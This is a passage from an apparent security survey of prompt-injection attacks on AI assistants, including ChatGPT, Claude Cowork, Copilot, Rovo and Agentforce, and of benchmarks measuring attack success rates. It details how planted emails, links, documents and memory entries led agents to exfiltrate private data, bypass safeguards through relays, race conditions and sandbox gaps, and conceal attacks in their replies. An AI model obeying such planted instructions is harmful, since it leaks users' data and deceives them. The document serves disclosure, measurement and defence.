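Claude Cowork had a similar weakness. Claude ran its code in an isolated environment that blocked almost all internet traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. That service also accepts files from other customers, so Claude could upload the victim's loan document, which contained partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without the victim approving any step. PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and then used a different document and task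 to extract customer records through the same route with the more resistant Opus 4.5.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. After the Cowork disclosure, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the isolated environment.

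Allowlists can also go out of date. A domain on Salesforce's allowlist had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received the customer data there. By 8 September 2025, Salesforce had recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on the list, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

**Browsing on the provider's servers.** In ShadowLeak, Deep Research opened the attacker's web address, with the private data attached, from OpenAI's systems rather than the victim's browser. An employer monitoring its staff's computers and network traffic would not have seen the request, and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Radware says ChatGPT restricted the addresses from which it loaded images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

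Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, had the same kind of vulnerability. Rovo can read customers' work tickets in Jira and their documents in Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets using an uploaded guide. Rovo sent tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's site without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only the suggested ticket changes.

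The attack worked even if the administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching but left it the tool that opened web pages. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number, then sent nothing further in over two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

The attack in Check Point's September finding used a second ChatGPT account to receive the stolen data, so the attacker needed no server of their own. ChatGPT runs code in containers, small environments that cannot contact each other or connect directly to the internet, but all of them could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could leave data on that service, and a container from another account could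 read it. The attacker's ChatGPT session left a task there. The victim's session picked it up during an ordinary reply, read the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the email data back through the same service.

The victim saw a normal answer. The only hint was a label beside it, and medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT logged this label only after reading the data. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the service. According to medianet, Check Point also traces the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the same internal service.

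This was the second hole that Check Point had found in the isolation of ChatGPT's containers in about six months. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a path from a container to the public internet, through which a malicious prompt or custom GPT could leak messages and uploaded files. OpenAI closed that path on 20 February 2026. Both findings concern ordinary computer infrastructure more than the model, because although the model had to follow the attacker's instruction, the data could leave only through a connection that engineers had missed.

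### Instructions saved in memory

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. An attack can last longer if the assistant has a memory, a store of notes about the user that it consults in later chats. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saved the attacker's instructions to its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. The task could be to leak the conversation or read a connected account.

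Radware reported this to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses and tried to keep ChatGPT's memory separate from its connectors, but Radware found ways around both. OpenAI fixed the new flaws on 16 December. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that doesn't require stealing any data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* separately reported seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including some that persisted and some that leaked users' memories.

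When an attack leaves saved instructions behind, closing the route it used does not delete them, so the provider may also have to find and remove them.

A model that saves a hostile instruction may not act on it. In October 2026, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* measured the two steps separately. The tests exposed each model to text containing an attacker's address, then checked in a later session whether the model sent data there. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so in at least nine of ten runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although they saved the address in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved the address in only one of ten runs and leaked data in one.

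These samples are small. GPT-5.5 leaked nothing in its first ten runs and then leaked data in eight of the next thirty. Even with zero leaks in 40 runs, the true leak rate could be as high as 8.8%. A saved instruction that one model doesn't follow could also take effect later if the operator switches the product to another model.

The table sets out the main indirect cases one by one. Only ZombieAgent left instructions in the assistant's memory.

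| Case and finder | Way in | Data at risk | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, Invariant Labs, May 2025 | Issue on a public repository | Private repositories | Public pull request | Scanning, filtering and an optional lockdown mode, August to December 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, Radware, September 2025 | Email | Gmail | Browsing on OpenAI's servers | Early August 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, Noma Security, September 2025 | Public sales form | Customer records | Expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | By 8 September 2025 |
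| ZombieAgent, Radware, reported September 2025 | Email or shared file | Connected accounts, chats and memories | Browsing on OpenAI's servers | 16 December 2025 |
| Superhuman, PromptArmor, January 2026 | Email or web page | Mail and connected accounts | Images and web browsing | 8 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, PromptArmor, January 2026 | Uploaded document | Files on the user's computer | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Update under way in January 2026 |
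| Atlassian Rovo, PromptArmor, 2026 | Uploaded document | Jira and Confluence | Opening a web address | None at publication |
| ChatGPT containers, Check Point Research, September 2026 | Pasted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Gmail and other connected accounts | Second ChatGPT account | Closed before publication |

### What a case report can establish

A working demonstration shows only that an attack worked in one version of a product with particular settings. The evidence for that is strong, especially where the vendor reproduced the attack or changed the product in response. OpenAI, Salesforce and Superhuman each did one or the other.

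The reports give much less information about how easily an attack would work on an ordinary user. Radware reports a 100% success rate for ShadowLeak, but that figure describes the final version, tested repeatedly on a mailbox the researchers had prepared. The first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious, and later versions worked some of the time. The figure shows that a determined attacker could make the attack reliable, but not how often hostile emails succeed. Case reports alone cannot provide that rate, because researchers report the products they managed to break and seldom list the ones they could not.

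The reports also do not show whether criminals used the same attack paths. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) cites Radware's statement that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting ShadowLeak, and The Hacker News (2026) reports the same about the container flaw that OpenAI fixed in February. This is at most mildly reassuring, because ShadowLeak's traffic left from OpenAI's servers and Rovo's chat history looked normal afterwards, so victims would have had little to notice. The companies that run the servers could check much more easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4, but such scores do not measure whether anyone has exploited a flaw.

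Many of those who find these flaws also sell protection against them. Radware promotes its product for protecting agents in its ShadowLeak article. Invariant Labs recommends its own scanner and rule-enforcing software as remedies for the GitHub problem. PromptArmor monitors the AI products that companies buy, and Noma Security had recently raised $100 million for its agent-security platform when it announced ForcedLeak. These companies have a commercial reason to pick alarming examples and describe them in alarming terms, though it would be hard to fake a flaw that the affected vendor then confirms and repairs.

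Vendors have the opposite incentive. Eurostar accused the researchers who reported its chatbot's flaws of blackmail, and Atlassian stopped replying to PromptArmor. When the two sides disagree about how serious a flaw was, the vendor's changes to the product are usually better evidence than either side's description. No such change confirms the flaw reported in Atlassian's Rovo, so the evidence for it comes from PromptArmor's own screenshots and server logs.

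## Microsoft Copilot from 2025 to 2026: one product through repeated fixes

Researchers published five named attacks on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, between June 2025 and December 2026. Two teams returned to it after Microsoft had fixed what they found the first time. Comparing these attacks can help show whether a fix made the next attack harder to carry out. A report on a single flaw can't show this because it usually ends with the fix.

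Microsoft offers Copilot in two main editions. Copilot Personal, for consumers, remembers things about the user and can connect to accounts such as Gmail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for workplaces, can read any company mail, chats and files that the employee using it is allowed to open.

### EchoLeak: one email to a workplace account

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, published EchoLeak on 11 June 2025. The attacker only had to send an email to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Copilot read the email, it followed the instructions inside and leaked private data from the user's account. Fortune (2025) listed emails, spreadsheets and chats among the data at risk. Aim Security called it the first known zero-click attack on a major AI application, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

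The attack had to get past several protections that Copilot already had, one after another. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes one of them, a classifier Microsoft built to detect prompt injection in outside content. CyberInsider adds that the researchers used text formatting to help get the data out.

Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. It is unclear how long the fix took. A repost on techwormom.pages.dev dates the discovery to January 2025, which would mean up to five months, but the repost is weak evidence.

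### Reprompt: a link that typed for the user

The next attack affected Copilot Personal and needed one click. *Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site that contained a prompt. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. The attack worked even if the victim had not connected any other account. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details from past chats.

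Copilot leaked the data by opening web addresses that contained it. The attacker's server could answer each request with new instructions, so the theft continued even if the victim closed the chat. A safeguard in Copilot removed sensitive data from such requests, but Varonis found that it covered only the first request. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026.

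As with the pasted prompts in Check Point's ChatGPT case, the stranger's text reached the model as the user's own message, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from retrieved data would have followed it. The flaw was in the web page, which ran a prompt the user had neither written nor approved.

### SearchLeak: the same way in, with company data behind it

Varonis had said in January that Reprompt did not affect workplace customers. Its researchers then tried the same kind of link on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search function, and it worked. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that the result surprised them because the workplace edition was supposed to have extra guardrails.

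A single click now exposed the victim's work email, calendar and company files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* identifies sign-in codes and password-reset links in the inbox as the most urgent targets, since they often remain valid for several minutes.

Varonis got the data out by combining the injected prompt with two kinds of flaw that web developers have known about for years. One was a race condition, an error that depends on which of two events happens first. Microsoft's software converted any web code in Copilot's answer to plain text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested an image before the safeguard ran.

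The other was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request for them. Copilot's page loaded images only from an allowlist of domains, which included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's servers would then contact the attacker's server and pass on the data. Taler says the attack needed all three weaknesses.

Nobody has published the date Varonis reported SearchLeak. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) records that Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 30 April and published the entry on 4 June. The fix was in place by then.

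### CoSnitch: eight months to a fix

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) returned to links that carry a prompt into Copilot Personal. By then, these links normally just filled in the text box and the user still had to press Enter, but an undocumented setting made the prompt run automatically. Copilot revealed the setting to the researchers while explaining why such an attack could not work.

The injected prompt could make Copilot read the victim's earlier chats and saved memories, as well as Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and OneDrive if the victim had connected them. As in Reprompt, Copilot sent the data out by opening a web address. In a separate test, Varonis showed that a hostile web page could add instructions to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. Those instructions stayed until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password.

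Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix on 18 August 2026, the longest documented repair time of the five cases. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft has not explained what it changed.

Microsoft also said that workplace customers were unaffected, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026). That is correct about the product, but work data could still be at risk. Lior Adar, the Varonis researcher credited with finding the flaw, replied that the people who use Copilot Personal are also office workers. Some of them forward work email to a personal account or keep work documents there.

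### ReLeak: email again, with three ways out

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works with the team that found EchoLeak. That team became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists work emails, chats and files as the data the attacks could reach.

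The attacks differed in how the data left:

- **Images.** Copilot put private data into an image address, and Bing's servers passed it to the attacker.
- **Generated files.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained private data. Microsoft's own background processing then contacted the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian-language report, says this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.
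- **Code.** Copilot can run programs in an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no network access. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The first fix therefore took between 28 and 50 days, and the other two took between 83 and 109 days.

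| Attack and finder | Edition | Way in | Data within reach | Older flaw or weakness used | Time to fix | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Aim Labs | Microsoft 365 | Email, zero-click | Work email, files and chats | Formatting that helped get data past safeguards | Unclear, possibly up to five months | Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before customers were affected |
| Reprompt, Varonis | Personal | Link, one-click | Name, location, chats and memories | Link that ran a prompt, and a safeguard that covered only the first request | 135 days | No reported victims |
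| SearchLeak, Varonis | Microsoft 365 | Link, one-click | Work email, calendar and files | Race condition and server-side request forgery | Unpublished | Microsoft recorded none |
| CoSnitch, Varonis | Personal | Link, one-click; web page for the memory attack | Connected mail, files and calendar, chats and memories | Undocumented link setting | About eight months | Microsoft recorded none, and Varonis saw none |
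| ReLeak, Cato AI Labs | Microsoft 365 | Email, zero-click | Work email, files and chats | Requests relayed by Microsoft's servers, and a failure of isolation | 28 to 109 days | Cato knew of none |

### Why the severity ratings disagree

SearchLeak's severity ratings seem to contradict each other. Microsoft labeled it "Critical", the highest level in its own rating system, but gave it a medium CVSS score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it a high score of 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026).

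The two scores differ because of one judgement. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft counted the victim's click as necessary user interaction, while the database assessed the flaw as needing none. For a flaw that exposes data but doesn't alter it or disrupt the service, and whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the CVSS 3.1 formula is

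score = 6.42 × C + 8.22 × V × K × P × U, rounded up to one decimal place

C is 0.56 when the loss of confidentiality is high. V is 0.85 for an attack over a network, K is 0.77 for one that needs no unusual conditions, and P is 0.85 for an attacker who needs no account. Both raters chose these four values. U is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The total is 6.43 in the first case and 7.48 in the second, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

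Microsoft's choice fits Varonis's attack better, since the victim had to click. The database's analysts may not have known this. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) dates their assessment to 8 June, a week before news outlets reported the details, and Microsoft's short public description does not mention a click. The change log shows the assessment that produces a score of 7.5, although The Next Web disputed that the database had ever given that score.

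Microsoft assigns the "Critical" label separately from the CVSS score. In March 2026, it labeled a Copilot flaw with a score of 5.3 "Critical" (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-24299*, 2026) and gave another with a score of 7.1 the lower label "Important" (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-26133*, 2026). TechRadar reported SearchLeak as "10/10 critical", but Microsoft never gave it that score, and TechRadar apparently inferred it from the label.

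CoSnitch also needed one click, yet Microsoft scored its severity at 8.8. Microsoft judged that CoSnitch, unlike SearchLeak, could let an attacker seriously alter data and disrupt the service as well as read private information. The memory attack helps explain the judgment about altering data.

User interaction is also hard to judge in zero-click attacks, because the victim still has to use Copilot. Antipov reports that the score for ReLeak's code route rose from 7.4 to 8.6. For a data leak that reaches beyond the vulnerable component, the CVSS formula gives 7.4 with user interaction and 8.6 without it. The raters may therefore have stopped counting an ordinary question to Copilot as user interaction, although other changes could produce the same scores.

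For most software, administrators use these scores to decide which updates to install first. Microsoft fixed these flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and the dispute over 6.5 and 7.5 made little practical difference to them. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company published the SearchLeak entry for transparency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA separately assesses whether anyone has exploited a flaw, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* lists CISA's finding for SearchLeak as "none".

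### Did the fixes change how Copilot treats hostile text?

One reading of the series is that each fix blocked one route for data to leave but left Copilot just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Cato's researchers lean toward this reading, concluding in a passage that Faisal quotes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

The comparison between EchoLeak and ReLeak is the best evidence for this. More than a year after EchoLeak was disclosed, the same team attacked the same edition of Copilot by the same route, and Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to stop any of the three new attacks. Email from strangers could still direct Copilot despite the fixes made after EchoLeak.

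This reading may even be too generous to Microsoft, because it is not clear that every fix fully closed the route it was meant to close. SearchLeak sent data out through Bing, and Microsoft had announced a fix by 4 June 2026. Within eleven weeks, Cato had reported another attack that used Bing in a similar way and didn't need a click. Either the first fix was too narrow or Bing had a second route close to the first.

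The three one-click attacks are much weaker evidence of how readily the model obeys an attacker, because Copilot received the attacker's text as a message from its own user. They show that Microsoft did not secure the same feature in every edition of Copilot. Links could still run prompts in the workplace edition months after Varonis had reported the problem in the personal one.

The disclosures of EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak span a year, not the six months that The Next Web reports. The Next Web also says each attack bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish, but Reprompt affected a different edition of Copilot from the other two. CoSnitch does not fit that pattern either, since Varonis reported it before Microsoft had released the fix for Reprompt.

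The claim that the model's behaviour did not change at all is also hard to support. According to Antipov, Cato used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and revise the next attempt, so Copilot did resist some of the attempts. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether its resistance improved without knowing how many attempts failed in 2025 and how many in 2026. Sending the EchoLeak email to later versions, with the old route for getting data out restored, would help show this, but no one has published such a test.

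### Did attacks become harder?

A more favourable reading is that Microsoft's layers of protection made attacks harder, and that this helps explain why there are no known victims. SearchLeak and CoSnitch offer some support for this. SearchLeak worked only when three separate weaknesses were present. In Reprompt, a prompt in a link ran by itself, but CoSnitch needed a hidden setting to make that happen, which suggests that Microsoft had tightened the feature at some point.

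Unlike makers of ordinary software, Microsoft can fix Copilot for every customer by changing it on its own servers, without customers having to install anything. But customers cannot install a fix early, so everyone who used the affected features of Copilot Personal remained exposed to CoSnitch for the eight months Microsoft took to fix it.

Attacks on Copilot did not become steadily harder. EchoLeak already had to get past several protections in 2025, and the attacks published in December 2026 still needed no click from the user. Meanwhile, Microsoft had given Copilot more ways to send data out, so new features could make some attacks easier even as fixes made others harder. ReLeak, for example, used Copilot's ability to create files and run code.

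Finding flaws may also take less time and money than it used to. Cato used AI agents for much of the repetitive testing, and Varonis got an important detail of CoSnitch from Copilot's answers. Neither team has published its hours or costs, which would be the best measure of difficulty.

The evidence on harm is more favourable to Microsoft, but it is stronger in some cases than others. Microsoft, which can check its own servers, made statements about EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. The only clear statement about ReLeak comes from the researchers. The summary above Faisal's article attributes the claim that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato, which said only that it knew of no affected customers.

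Even Microsoft could have missed some attacks. Varonis says the request carrying stolen data in CoSnitch looked like any other request Copilot made to open a web page. Microsoft credits three people with finding the flaw, including one of its own employees and one person at Varonis. If they found it independently, a criminal could have found it too.

The five attacks are also only the ones that researchers named and described in public. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in January 2026, with a score of 9.3, the same score The Next Web gives for EchoLeak. But the entry gives few details beyond the fact that Copilot failed to check some input properly and that an outsider could obtain information.

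## How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

Controlled tests count failed attacks as well as successful ones, unlike reports on single flaws. They produce an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal, as each study defines it. For models released since the start of 2025, published rates range from zero to over 90%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers counted differently.

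### How a test works

Debenedetti and colleagues set a pattern for these tests in *AgentDojo* (2024). They built simulated accounts that change as an agent works in them, in four settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, the chat application Slack, and an office with mail, calendar and files. In each test case, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising unread mail and forwarding the summary to a team leader. An attacker has placed text in something the agent will read during the task, such as one of the emails, to make it do something else, for instance send a copy of the calendar to an outside server.

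When the agent stops, a program inspects the accounts to check whether the agent leaked the calendar data and, separately, whether the team leader received the summary the user requested. Without the second check, an agent that refused to open any mail would get a perfect score.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also tests whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when it is presented as the user's own request. Without this check, an agent that can't export a calendar would look secure against an attack that tells it to export one.

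AgentDojo started with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, and by June 2026 it offered over 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. Its creators acknowledged that their attacks were relatively simple. Newer benchmarks also make the user's tasks harder. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and third-party instructions that help the agent do its job. An agent that ignored every instruction in the material it read would do badly on AgentDyn, just as it would fail to handle a legitimate refund request sent by email.

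### Paying people to attack

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to test what determined attackers could achieve by revising failed attempts, which a fixed set of attacks cannot show. The UK government's AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces and services. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of harmful behaviour the organisers had set as a target.

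Participants could type to the agent (direct injection) or plant text in data it would read (indirect injection). Direct injection succeeded 5.7% of the time on average and indirect injection 27.1%. The two methods covered different mixes of goals, so the overall comparison is inexact, but the gap was similar for confidentiality breaches alone, at 7.8% and 29.8%.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single try made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition. All 19 models are now well behind the newest ones.

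A successor competition tested only indirect injection and required the agent's final reply to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong, a condition that matters for private accounts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked which emails were urgent, and a hostile marketing email was designed to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

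Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent. Participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, while a stranger who sends an email usually knows neither. But requiring the agent's reply to hide the attack lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in only about half of those. For Opus 4.5, the reply hid about a quarter of the harmful actions. An attacker who needs the data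 only once may not care whether the victim finds out afterwards, and for that attacker the published rates are too low to be an upper bound.

The researchers also tested whether attacks that worked on one model worked on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack developed against a strong model can therefore endanger people whose assistants run on other models.

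### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, covers newer models and longer tasks. PromptArmor took office tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor then used an automated process to add attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attacker's goals include data exfiltration, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

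Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate of the 22 models, at 2.4%. Gemini 4 Argon followed at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 10.0% each. Fifteen models fell between 15.2% and 51.4%. Reflection's Beam 1.0 was at 72.9% and Grok 4.5 at 91.4%. The average for the 21 models in the original release, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon, was 34.9%.

The margins of error are 2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon, 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance, but Gemini 4 Carbon's probably is not.

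PromptArmor labels the chart "k=5" but does not explain the label beside it. It could mean that PromptArmor ran each case five times and averaged the results, or that the attacker had five tries at each case and needed only one to work, which is close to how Anthropic uses k. Every rate on the chart is a multiple of 1/210, which fits either 42 cases with five runs each or 210 cases with five tries each.

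If the rates are averages over single runs, an attack on Fable 5.2 works one time in ten. If they instead count an attack as successful when any of five tries works, and the tries are independent, a single try works about 2.1% of the time on Fable 5.2 and about 39% of the time on Grok 4.5.

The published margins of error are close to what 210 independent trials would give. Repeated runs of the same case are not independent, so if there were only 42 cases, the true margins are wider.

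PromptArmor sells security services and promotes the benchmark partly on its high success rates against leading models, so it has a reason to pick attacks that work. Picking attacks this way affects the overall success rates more than the models' ranking, as long as every model faced the same attacks and PromptArmor did not develop them on particular models. The leaderboard also combines results for all of the attacker's goals, so the 10.0% figure for Fable 5.2 is not the rate at which it leaks data.

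### What the providers publish

Providers usually release a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, spread over 37 scenarios, and ran the tests itself.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
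|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other companies, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a graphical interface, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.0% when it worked through tool calls, which is how an assistant normally reaches a mailbox.

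Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's dedicated protections against injection, while models from other companies may have had theirs on. If anything, this put Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic did leave on its filters for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, which passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made no visible difference to the success rate. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that went to the older model and in four of the 5,471 that stayed with Fable 5.1.

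A stronger reason not to take the 1.0% as the risk from a serious attacker is that nobody designed these attacks to beat Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that participants had targeted in the competitions, because they had tailored many of the attacks to those models. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but someone who spent a few weeks attacking only Fable 5.1 could well do better.

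OpenAI's published figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The lower score for indirect injection is consistent with the 2025 competition's finding that planted text is more dangerous than typed text.

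VentureBeat compared what the companies had published by late spring 2026. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single score from a test of known attacks on connectors and did not show how the attack success rate rose with more attempts. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, so the comparative evidence on Gemini comes largely from outsiders with interests of their own, such as PromptArmor and Anthropic.

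The rates for GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1 may not hold for their successors. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November.

### Leaks among cooperating agents

All of these tests exposed a single agent to the hostile text. Many companies instead use an orchestrator, a central agent that splits up a request and hands the parts to specialised agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one piece of planted text could steer such a group of agents.

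The test system had one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent email notifications. The database held a public table and a private one with Social Security numbers. The system enforced permissions outside the model, so users without permission to see the private table could not access it through any form of direct injection.

The attacker instead put text in the public table and waited for a user with more rights to ask a routine question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent then read the planted text and used that user's permissions to fetch the private numbers. It then got the notification agent, through the orchestrator, to email them to the attacker. Every permission check worked as designed, as with Hardy's compiler.

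Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times. They used ten attacks, each in two versions, only one of which relied on knowing how the database was organised. They combined these with five user questions and three sizes of database, and ran every combination ten times. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address, so a leak to the wrong address was a failure. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data at least once.

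The study reports the result as an expected number of queries per successful attack,

E = ⌈ total runs / successful runs ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1% success rate gives an E of 100. This is a natural measure for planted text, because the attacker writes it once and every later question that retrieves it is another try. An E of 100 might mean a few days of ordinary use in a busy office. The figure is an average over attacks of different strength, though, and a single good one may need far fewer queries.

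The models date from 2025, and all the attacks were written in advance. Claude Sonnet 4's clean record is based on 20 texts, which is much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent attempts would be. The study also has no matching test in which a single agent has both tools, so it cannot show whether dividing the work among agents makes leaks more or less likely.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

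Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeed 0.5%, 2.5% or 63% of the time, depending on the test and how success is counted. The 0.5% covers every attempt against it, including clumsy ones, in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The 2.5% comes from replaying 2,679 attacks that had each already worked against at least one model. The 63% is the chance that at least one of a hundred strong attempts works, in what VentureBeat says were coding tasks. Because the three rates measure different things, averaging them would not be meaningful.

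| Test | Attacks | Tries behind each rate | What counts as success | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | People revising as they went | One user session | The agent breaks its rules | 27.1% on average for indirect injection |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People revising as they went | One attempt | In most scenarios, a harmful action and a reply that hides it | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, in Anthropic's card | Replayed from competitions | 1, 10 or 15 attempts | The agent follows the injected instruction | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1 |
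| PromptArmor | Generated automatically | Unclear ("k=5") | The attacker's goal | 2.4% to 91.4% |
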